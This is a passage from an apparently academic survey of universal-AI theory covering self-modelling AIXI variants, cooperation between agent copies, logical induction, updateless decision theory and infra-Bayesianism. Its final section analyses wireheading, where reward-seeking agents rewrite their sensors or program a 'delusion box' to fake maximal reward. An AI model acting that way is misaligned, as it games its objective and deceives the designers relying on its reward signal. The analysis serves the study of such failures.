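One way to repair this example is for the agent to keep a separate self-model and not update it on the action it is considering. The agent then stays 99 percent sure of its true policy, and it values jumping at about 0.94. Catt and colleagues' formula for action values works this way, although Wyeth, who follows the opposite convention, notes that they are inconsistent on this point. Wyeth and colleagues call the first convention one-step causal decision theory and the second one-step evidential decision theory.

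The other is exploration. If the agent acts at random in 1 percent of cycles, the correct hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 1/200. Suppose the other hypotheses have a combined weight of 0.001 and all predict a jump with certainty. After a jump, the correct hypothesis still has about 83 percent of the weight, which is enough for the agent to jump. Neither calculation proves a general theorem. Kim and Lee's result does not provide one either, because it concerns what Self-AIXI learns in the long run, not what follows from initial self-trust.

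### Agents inside one predicted universe

In November 2025, the Google team, which includes Hutter, developed the single-prior approach into a general theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from universes, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe may contain other learning agents. The agent has a mixture $\rho$ over universes and updates it on the whole history of actions and percepts.

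The team studies agents that plan different distances ahead. A one-step planner chooses like self-reflective AIXI. A $k$-step planner optimises its next $k$ actions and uses its self-model to predict the rest. Under additional assumptions, every $k$-step planner comes to act like an agent that plans its whole future. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step plans, planning another $k$ steps has the effect of planning $2k$ steps, and so on.

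In this framework, beliefs about the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ can be linked. The team measures the link in a universe $\lambda$ by what it calls the degree of functional similarity:

$$S(\lambda)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If a policy and an environment each have a prior weight of 1/1000 but occur together with weight 1/2000, their joint weight is 500 times the product of their separate weights, a difference of about 9 bits. This makes the upper limit on the agent's total prediction error in that universe about 9 bits lower than for an agent with separate beliefs. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the prior treats policy and environment as independent, and a one-step planner behaves exactly like Self-AIXI.

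All this requires a prior that includes universes whose agents use that same prior. A reflective oracle can provide one. The team also proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which needs no separate oracle. The programs in its hypothesis class use the inductor's own predictions, which in turn depend on what the programs output. The team proves that a predictor exists that is consistent with both dependencies.

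An oracle answers questions about individual programs, while the inductor directly gives an agent the forecasts it needs. The inductor's guarantee covers agents that use the same inductor, so the problem of what agents must share seems to remain.

### Why near-copies can cooperate

Two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $s$, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth $2s$ and defecting is worth

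$$s+3(1-s)=3-2s$$

Cooperation is better if $s$ is above 3/4. For near-copies with $s=0.9$, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The agents only need beliefs in which their own choice is evidence about the other's, whereas many earlier accounts of cooperation between similar programs require the agents to inspect each other's code.

The team shows how such beliefs can arise from experience. Two identical agents play many rounds but care only about the current one, so each round is a new one-shot dilemma. Each agent starts with a belief $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a prior over deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects for the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the belief in a copy is

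$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once this belief is above one half. The following numbers are an illustration with $\alpha=0.2$.

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Belief in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. If $m_k$ tends to 0.1, the agents eventually cooperate when $\alpha$ is above about 0.09 and defect forever when it is smaller.

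The team argues that a preference for simple universes favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents. This is true if we compare the copy with a single unrelated agent of similar complexity. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the unrelated one takes 1,000 more. But the decision to cooperate depends on the combined weight of all possible opponents, including very simple ones, and that weight may be close to a copy's or greater. The balance then depends on how many bits it takes to express "the same agent again" on the universal machine. A simplicity prior therefore makes $\alpha$ positive but does not guarantee a large $\alpha$.

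### New kinds of equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma, because either player could gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. The team therefore defines two other standards. One is the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The team proves that in repeated games, agents that plan fully ahead come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the prior contains the true universe and gives every possible history some probability.

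The second standard, the embedded equilibrium, requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them deviated. They use the true probabilities for actions they really take, and a shared distribution $q$ over universes that respect the known relationships between the agents for all other actions. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if $q$ includes only universes in which copies act alike. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, for a $q$ in which the other agents' policies stay fixed. The team proves convergence towards embedded equilibria for repeated games in which all players start with the same mixture.

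The guarantees are weaker in more general environments, where agents do not know the reward function and may not see each other's actions. This is because an agent with a dogmatic prior may never test its beliefs.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist objects that neither player's choice affects the other's. Defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other player defects.

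Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives this view a precise form for universal priors. Like the Google team, Ortega puts a mixture over programs that generate both actions and observations. But the weight of program $p$ after $t$ cycles is proportional to

$$w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid h_k\,a_k)$$

where $\nu_p$ is the probability assignment of program $p$ and $h_k$ is the history before cycle $k$. The product contains no probabilities of the agent's own actions, so only observations can change the weights, as in AIXI's mixture. Ortega's own agent imitates patterns of behaviour and does not maximise reward. A reward maximiser that followed this rule would predict the same move from its opponent whether it cooperated or defected, and so it would always defect.

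If the rule also applies to past actions, an agent in the repeated game can't learn that its opponent is a copy. The copy and the independent opponent are equally likely to defect for three rounds, since both policies come from the same prior. The agent's belief in a copy would therefore stay at 0.20 even after a thousand rounds of identical moves, though an outside observer would suspect a copy long before that. A causal reasoner can avoid this by treating past actions as evidence and excluding only the action under consideration. It would then recognise its copy and still defect. Two such agents get 1 each, while two evidential agents get 2 each. An agent playing against an exact copy can't get the 3 that goes to a lone defector, because both make the same move.

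The objection is stronger when it concerns how a deviation would come about. After long cooperation, both agents are nearly certain that both will cooperate. If an agent assigns the remaining tiny probability to both defecting, it expects the other to defect whenever it considers defecting itself, and so it cooperates. If it assigns that probability to defecting alone, it expects the other to keep cooperating, and so it defects. The first belief fits a deviation caused by the reasoning the copies share, while the second fits a random bit flip in one of the two computers. As long as both agents cooperate, their experience supports both beliefs equally well.

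A false belief in similarity can therefore last. Suppose an agent with $\alpha$ above one half meets a program that always cooperates. Their first moves match, so the agent becomes more confident that it has met a copy. It earns 2 per round forever and never discovers that it could earn 3. If the program always defected instead, the agent would discover its mistake after one round.

In a related example, an agent with entirely causal beliefs also learns to cooperate. It gives prior weight $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its action, and the condition on $\alpha$ for lasting cooperation is the same. The agent falsely believes that its choice causes the other player to cooperate, but nothing it sees refutes this belief. Stable cooperation is therefore not evidence that the agents understand why they cooperate.

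An agent that reads its own source code faces a more severe version of the same difficulty, because it could become almost certain of what it will do and would then have to evaluate actions it considers nearly impossible. Wyeth points out that the reflective prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the calculation remains defined. What the agent would do as those probabilities approach zero is an open question.

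## What if no hypothesis is a complete model of the world?

With a reflective oracle, an agent can have a correct and complete hypothesis about a world that contains the agent itself. No physical agent has such an oracle. A robot's computer is a small part of the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of the world that includes itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) calls this limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. The true environment then has prior probability zero, and the agent's mixture is not guaranteed to dominate the truth, so the theorem that AIXI learns to predict correctly does not apply.

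False hypotheses can still be useful, but sometimes they fail badly. Gelb describes an agent that watches coin flips and assumes they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. If it starts with all biases equally likely, after $s$ heads in $n$ flips it gives heads a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails strictly alternate, this probability settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but does little harm. Suppose instead that the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives that run's outcome a probability of about 2/3, just as the sequence switches to the other outcome. It then favours the wrong outcome for roughly the first third of the next run, and these periods of error keep getting longer.

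A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. Suppose a device receives a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can submit a network of 50 points that are all connected to one another, and the answer will be 50 if the device measures connected groups and 1 if it measures unconnected ones. The reply was that such cases are contrived and that nobody could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

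### Logical induction

An agent that lacks the time to finish a calculation is uncertain about the result, even if it knows what the calculation is. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A conclusion must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

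*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to assign sensible probabilities to such statements and improve them over time. The method treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A theorem prover publishes new theorems each day. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and each trader's computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

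To define a good market, Garrabrant and colleagues ask what a trader's holdings might be worth. Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash, and let $W$ be any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that simple logic has not yet ruled out, given the theorems published by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)$$

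over all days $n$ and all such assignments $W$ has a lower limit but no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with the permitted computing time exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader's worst possible loss was $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 onwards, the trader makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore has to raise the price.

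A trader can correct an error in the prices without a model of the world. For example, it might only compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, which should be equal, and buy the cheaper one and sell the other. It can do this without any information about whether the sentence is true. In Solomonoff's mixture, by contrast, every hypothesis has to predict the entire sequence.

Prices and trades depend on each other, so the market might have no stable prices. For example, if the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" is priced below 50 cents, it is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring trades to change continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

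The algorithm combines the trades of a growing number of traders and limits how much each can lose. Each day, it finds prices at which this combination can gain at most a tiny amount. The combination therefore cannot make unlimited profits, so no trader in it can either.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of any logical inductor converge, and that the limits form a consistent probability distribution. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10 percent. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, though the prover often reaches that theorem much later. The limiting distribution also dominates Solomonoff's universal distribution, and it is limit-computable because each day's prices are computable.

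The theorems give no useful guarantee of how quickly prices converge. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and calculate a day after which the price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of $1. A computer could then determine whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the calculated day. If the sentence is unprovable, the computer would eventually find such a price, because its price settles below $1. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days.

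A logical inductor also only assigns probabilities. It does not choose actions or decide which calculations to spend time on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. In this theory, each hypothesis specifies which actions to take and how much reward they will yield. A rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose actions yield the specified rewards. Like AIXI's exploring successors, such an agent would be in danger in a world with traps, since it might test a hypothesis that specifies a fatal action.

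### Environments that respond to a policy

Newcomb's problem shows another way AIXI's hypotheses can be incomplete. AIXI can represent the version described earlier, in which one box is closed and the other holds $1,000. It sees what is in the closed box only after it chooses, so everything it could observe fits an environment that pays $1 million for taking only the closed box and $1,000 for taking both. If the game repeats often enough and AIXI tries both options, it can learn to take only the closed box.

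Now suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before it acts. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. In Hutter's framework, the probability of a percept depends only on earlier percepts and actions, so the large box must be equally likely to be full whatever the agent's policy. But the predictor's choice depends on what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, which may never happen.

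*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of Gelb's series, gives a definition that includes such cases. An ordinary environment assigns a probability $\nu(o\mid h,a)$ to the next observation $o$, given the history $h$ and the latest action $a$. In a Newcombian problem, the probability is $\nu(o\mid \pi,h)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's entire policy and $h$ now contains only observations.

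A predictor could also respond to the agent's uncertainty about its own choice, for example by filling the box only if the agent is at least 99 percent sure it will take one box. AIXI's mixture takes actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities, so AIXI has no degree of certainty for the predictor to measure.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) addresses such problems by having the agent choose a whole policy from the standpoint of its prior:

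$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid\text{the agent follows }\pi\big]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility, and the expectation uses the agent's beliefs before it observed anything. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory treats consequences as evidential decision theory does. But after an observation, the agent follows the best policy even if another action now looks better.

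AIXI also maximises value under its prior, but it loses nothing by updating. Its environments respond only to actions, so the plan that was best at the start is still best after every history it can lead to. This is no longer true if the world responds to the policy itself.

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example in which a perfect predictor, Omega, flips a coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the flip, a policy of refusing is worth $500 in expectation, and a policy of accepting $5. An updateless agent therefore refuses the $10 even after seeing tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails takes the $10, so it would have received nothing on heads.

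The formula for UDT requires the expected utility of every policy, but it does not specify how to calculate this for policies that the agent will not follow. If the agent is a deterministic program choosing between $5 and $10, "this program takes the $10" is a mathematical statement that may be false. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. An agent that takes the $5 might therefore know that it does so and still make absurd predictions about what would happen if it took the $10. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, such an agent cannot work out that it should choose differently. A theory of logical counterfactuals would determine which of these predictions are reasonable, but researchers have not found a satisfactory one.

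Logical induction does not provide a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. In 1993, a mathematician could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Logical inductors may also have sensible beliefs about this before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees it. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, has the same gap. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that an agent could avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood by supposing that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, since such agents are possible.

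### Wyeth's case against early commitment

UDT is attractive because an agent that follows it already keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it never needs to bind itself in advance. An agent "tiles" if it keeps its properties when it changes itself or builds successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT tile. Supporters also argue that if other agents would rewrite themselves to be updateless, designers might as well build updateless agents from the start.

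Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would often want to stop updating for the sake of future decisions. But the agent has no strong reason to ignore what it already knows. Suppose Omega returns every week and makes the same offer based on the same coin flip, which the agent knows came up tails. Under the agent's prior, refusing is still worth $495 more each week than accepting. After 100 weeks, the updateless agent has given up $1,000 to benefit a world in which the coin came up heads.

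A newly built UDT agent with a prior like Solomonoff's would make such sacrifices for a vast number of possible universes, most of which its designers already know are not ours. An ordinary Bayesian's bad prior may lose its influence as evidence accumulates, but a UDT agent's prior keeps its full influence on the choice of policy. The designers would lose out because of the agent's commitments to worlds they do not care about, so Wyeth considers it an alignment failure if such an agent becomes powerful.

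In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth adds that supporters of UDT disagree on how far back the prior standpoint should lie. In Dai's version, that standpoint also includes the agent's early beliefs about mathematics, so an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because of a mathematical mistake it has since corrected.

Wyeth prefers agents that update at least until they know as much as their designers, but acknowledges that an agent free to modify itself might do so immediately, while it still knows almost nothing. Designers could prevent a young agent from rewriting itself, or give it a prior that makes it cautious about doing so, but this does not settle when an agent should start making commitments. Still, the criticism shows that UDT needs a well-chosen prior more than AIXI does. Without such a prior and a theory of logical counterfactuals, UDT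 is a standard for choosing policies rather than a fully specified agent.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (Alexander Appel, whose island example appeared earlier) and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a more direct answer to the lack of a complete model. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave others open, without assigning them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kusum's reflective predictor also learns from incomplete models, but infra-Bayesianism adds a rule for choosing actions.

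The simplest kind of hypothesis uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that includes its limit points and every mixture of its members. For example, "the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8" describes a credal set. A hypothesis, called a law, assigns a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over histories to every policy $\pi$. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

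$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U]$$

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two levers. Each pays 1 or 0. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, perhaps a hostile one, chooses new probabilities within these ranges before every pull, so the agent can't use past results to predict the next one.

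The worst-case expected reward is 0.3 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second. Compared with the better lever, it loses at most 0.3 expected reward per pull, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Pulling the first lever could lose up to 0.5, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian agent first has to choose a prior over the pairs of probabilities. If it is certain that they are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first lever. With a uniform prior, it expects 0.5 and 0.6 and pulls the second, as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

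Gelb gives a case in which an ordinary prior is more misleading. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and can predict how the other player will bet on each. It asks whichever question it likes, and a correct bet wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian who thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and that his bets do not affect the answers. The bet looks favourable, so he takes it. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His expected result is

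$$\tfrac14\times 1.10-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475$$

An infra-Bayesian makes no assumption about how Omega selects its question, so the worst-case payoff of betting is negative and the agent refuses to bet. A Bayesian could also refuse by assigning enough probability to a link between its bets and Omega's selection, but its hypotheses would have to include that link.

Worst-case reasoning need not paralyse an agent, even though disaster is always possible, because a law can put an upper limit on the probability of disaster. The agent can also have an ordinary prior over many laws and reason about the worst case only within each one. A harder question is whether useful laws are simple enough for an agent to use. A law can be true without being complete, but "anything may happen" is true and gives no guidance. Some researchers suspect that laws detailed enough to guide an agent in the real world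 would again be too complex.

### Why the update rule needs an offset

Updating each distribution in a credal set separately can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a signal is equally likely to be red or green. If it is red, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if it succeeds. If it is green, the agent has no choice. The agent considers two distributions possible. Under $\mu_1$, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.2 and green pays 1. Under $\mu_2$, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.8 and green pays 0. The table gives the total expected reward before the signal.

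| Plan for red | Under $\mu_1$ | Under $\mu_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Safe reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to gamble on red. But if the agent sees red and updates both distributions by Bayes' rule, the worst case for the gamble is 0.2, so it takes the safe reward of 0.5.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching an offset to each distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is the offset. It gives a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. A set of a-measures that meets certain conditions is called an infradistribution, and its value for $f$ is the lowest that any of its members gives. When the agent observes an event $L$, each a-measure changes as follows:

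$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

In this formula, $L$ is 1 in histories where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the total reward under the agent's plan. The update keeps only the part of the measure that fits the observation and adds the expected reward from the rest to the offset. A final rescaling plays the same role as the division in Bayes' rule.

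In the example, after a red signal, $\mu_1$ has an offset of 0.5, because green would have come up and paid 1 with probability 0.5, and $\mu_2$ has an offset of 0. The gamble is now worth $0.5\times0.2+0.5=0.6$ under $\mu_1$ and $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ under $\mu_2$. The values of the gamble and the safe reward are the same as before the signal, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the same update rule in 1993, without a-measures.

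The offset makes the agent partly updateless, because its choice after red depends on what it could have earned after green. So Wyeth's concern about sacrifices for worlds that did not happen seems relevant here too, although an agent with a prior over laws can learn which laws fit its experience.

### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

Regret in this theory is how far the agent's worst-case performance under the true law falls short of the best it could guarantee if it knew that law. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied levers with fixed but unknown credal sets. In each round, the agent pulls a lever and an adversary picks any distribution from that lever's set. Kosoy gave an algorithm and proved an upper bound on its regret for certain classes of hypotheses, including the standard linear bandit problems, and proved lower bounds for special cases.

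*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends this line of work to more general models that assign sets of distributions. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures the conflict between earning reward and learning. Roughly, the coefficient is large if the agent can lose a lot of reward under a model that its observations barely distinguish from another. Another theorem carries over from Bayesian theory. If some policy can learn every law in a countable class, then a policy that is optimal for a prior giving each of those laws positive weight learns them too.

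Of the three approaches, infra-Bayesianism comes closest to a full agent like AIXI. It has hypotheses, a prior, an update rule and a choice rule, but it lacks an equivalent of Solomonoff's prior with an established theory of the resulting agent. Researchers have suggested describing laws in a formal language and giving more weight to shorter descriptions, which would produce an infra-Bayesian analogue of AIXI. This is still a research proposal, and the regret theorems cover much narrower classes of problems than AIXI's mixture does.

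### Predictors in infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism can represent a predictor by leaving its prediction open. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the hidden state of the world includes the policy that Omega, the predictor, has predicted, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. If the agent acts differently from the prediction, that branch is a logical contradiction and its probability disappears. The agent minimises its worst-case loss, and missing probability adds no loss, so contradictory branches do not count against a policy. AIXI treats semimeasure loss in the opposite way, because there missing probability brings no reward.

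In Newcomb's original problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1 million and 1 for receiving $1,000. If the agent takes one box, a correct prediction gives a loss of 0, and an incorrect prediction is contradictory. If it takes both boxes, a correct prediction gives a loss of 1. The agent therefore takes one box.

The same method gives good answers in two problems where one or both of the older decision theories fail. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner writes a letter demanding $1,000. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay, and the blackmailer sends it only if this is true. An owner who always pays loses $10,990 on average, while one who always refuses loses $10,000.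 In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 on heads. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
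| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The method has trouble with the transparent boxes described above. Suppose the agent would take only the large box if it were full, but Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both and leaves the large box empty. The agent can never contradict the prediction, so no probability disappears, and the worst case includes this mistake. A little noise solves the problem when the game repeats many times. If Omega fills the box by accident 1 percent of the time, a world where it always predicts wrongly loses 1 percent of its remaining probability in each round. After 500 rounds, less than 1 percent remains. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* gives a general condition under which an infra-Bayesian agent can approach the best policy in this way.

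### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The theory so far has a boundary between the agent and its world, across which actions and observations pass. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this boundary. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the outputs of computations, and different hypotheses may describe the physical world in different terms. A construction called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. The agent can locate itself by finding where its own program runs in the universe.

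Suppose a hypothesis leaves open whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and specifies that a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. The lamp's state then depends on the program's output, and this dependence is evidence that the universe runs the program. If the lamp would be on in either case, it provides no such evidence. The construction needs Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, because with ordinary probability distributions it wrongly implies that practically every program is always running.

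The main restriction is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can consider an additional computation good or neutral, but never bad. This conflicts with common human preferences, since most people would rather the universe did not contain a computation that reproduces a life of constant torture. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She still considers physicalism her best guess about how an agent inside the world should form beliefs.

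### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

Most work on infra-Bayesianism is purely theoretical. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the corner points that can determine a worst case. To check the program, they ran it with a single a-measure on four problems with two levers, and it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent.

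They then tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box is worth $10\alpha$ and taking both is worth $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent switched at 0.55, as it should. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. An evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate.

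In the most informative experiment, one lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another did so with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also had a chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000 (1 percent per pull, judging from the reported losses). The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over the levers but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that either always took the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling.

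| Risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
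| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents whose prior was badly wrong, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret there, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent kept avoiding the better lever because a run without a catastrophe never proves that the world is safe.

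These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Worst-case reasoning protects an agent against a prior that greatly underestimates a danger, but it can make the agent perform poorly when the danger is absent. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that they have not yet extended the method to large hypothesis classes or multi-step decisions.

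## Can AIXI be given a goal other than reward?

AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so AIXI tries to maximize a number it receives as input, whatever the number's source. Critics have long complained that such an agent would take control of the signal instead of doing its job. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Hutter once thought that a robot with AIXI as its brain was unlikely to hack its reward system, but in 2022 he co-wrote a paper that argues the opposite.

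*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid world with one tile that lets the agent rewrite its own sensors. From then on, every reward the agent receives is about $10^{16}$, the largest the software allows and more than it could get from anything else in the grid. An agent that heads for this tile is therefore correctly maximizing its reward.

### The delusion box

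In 2011, a year before their work on embedded agents, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the complaint a general form. They split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, through which all the inner environment's output passes on its way to the agent. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. If the inner environment produces $o^e_t$, the agent receives

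$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan like AIXI but have different utility functions.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be its probability that it has such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

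$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average of 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached a fixed goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value of that utility. If the box can produce the right observations in two cycles and actually reaching the goal takes seven, the agent uses the box whenever it assigns a probability above $2^{-5}$, or about 3 percent, to the box's existence.

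The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It could make many errors while learning the whole inner environment, so it programs the box to output something predictable and then sees nothing of the world. The reward-seeking agent can still observe the world, because it can replace only the reward and leave its other observations alone.

The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out hypotheses. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history $h$. In the first lever example, programs B and C remained after the first pull, with a combined weight of 3/16. Pulling the left lever again would leave this at 3/16, while pulling the right one would reduce it to 1/8 or 1/16, so the agent pulls right. A delusion box is useless to it because observations the agent wrote itself cannot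 distinguish one inner environment from another.

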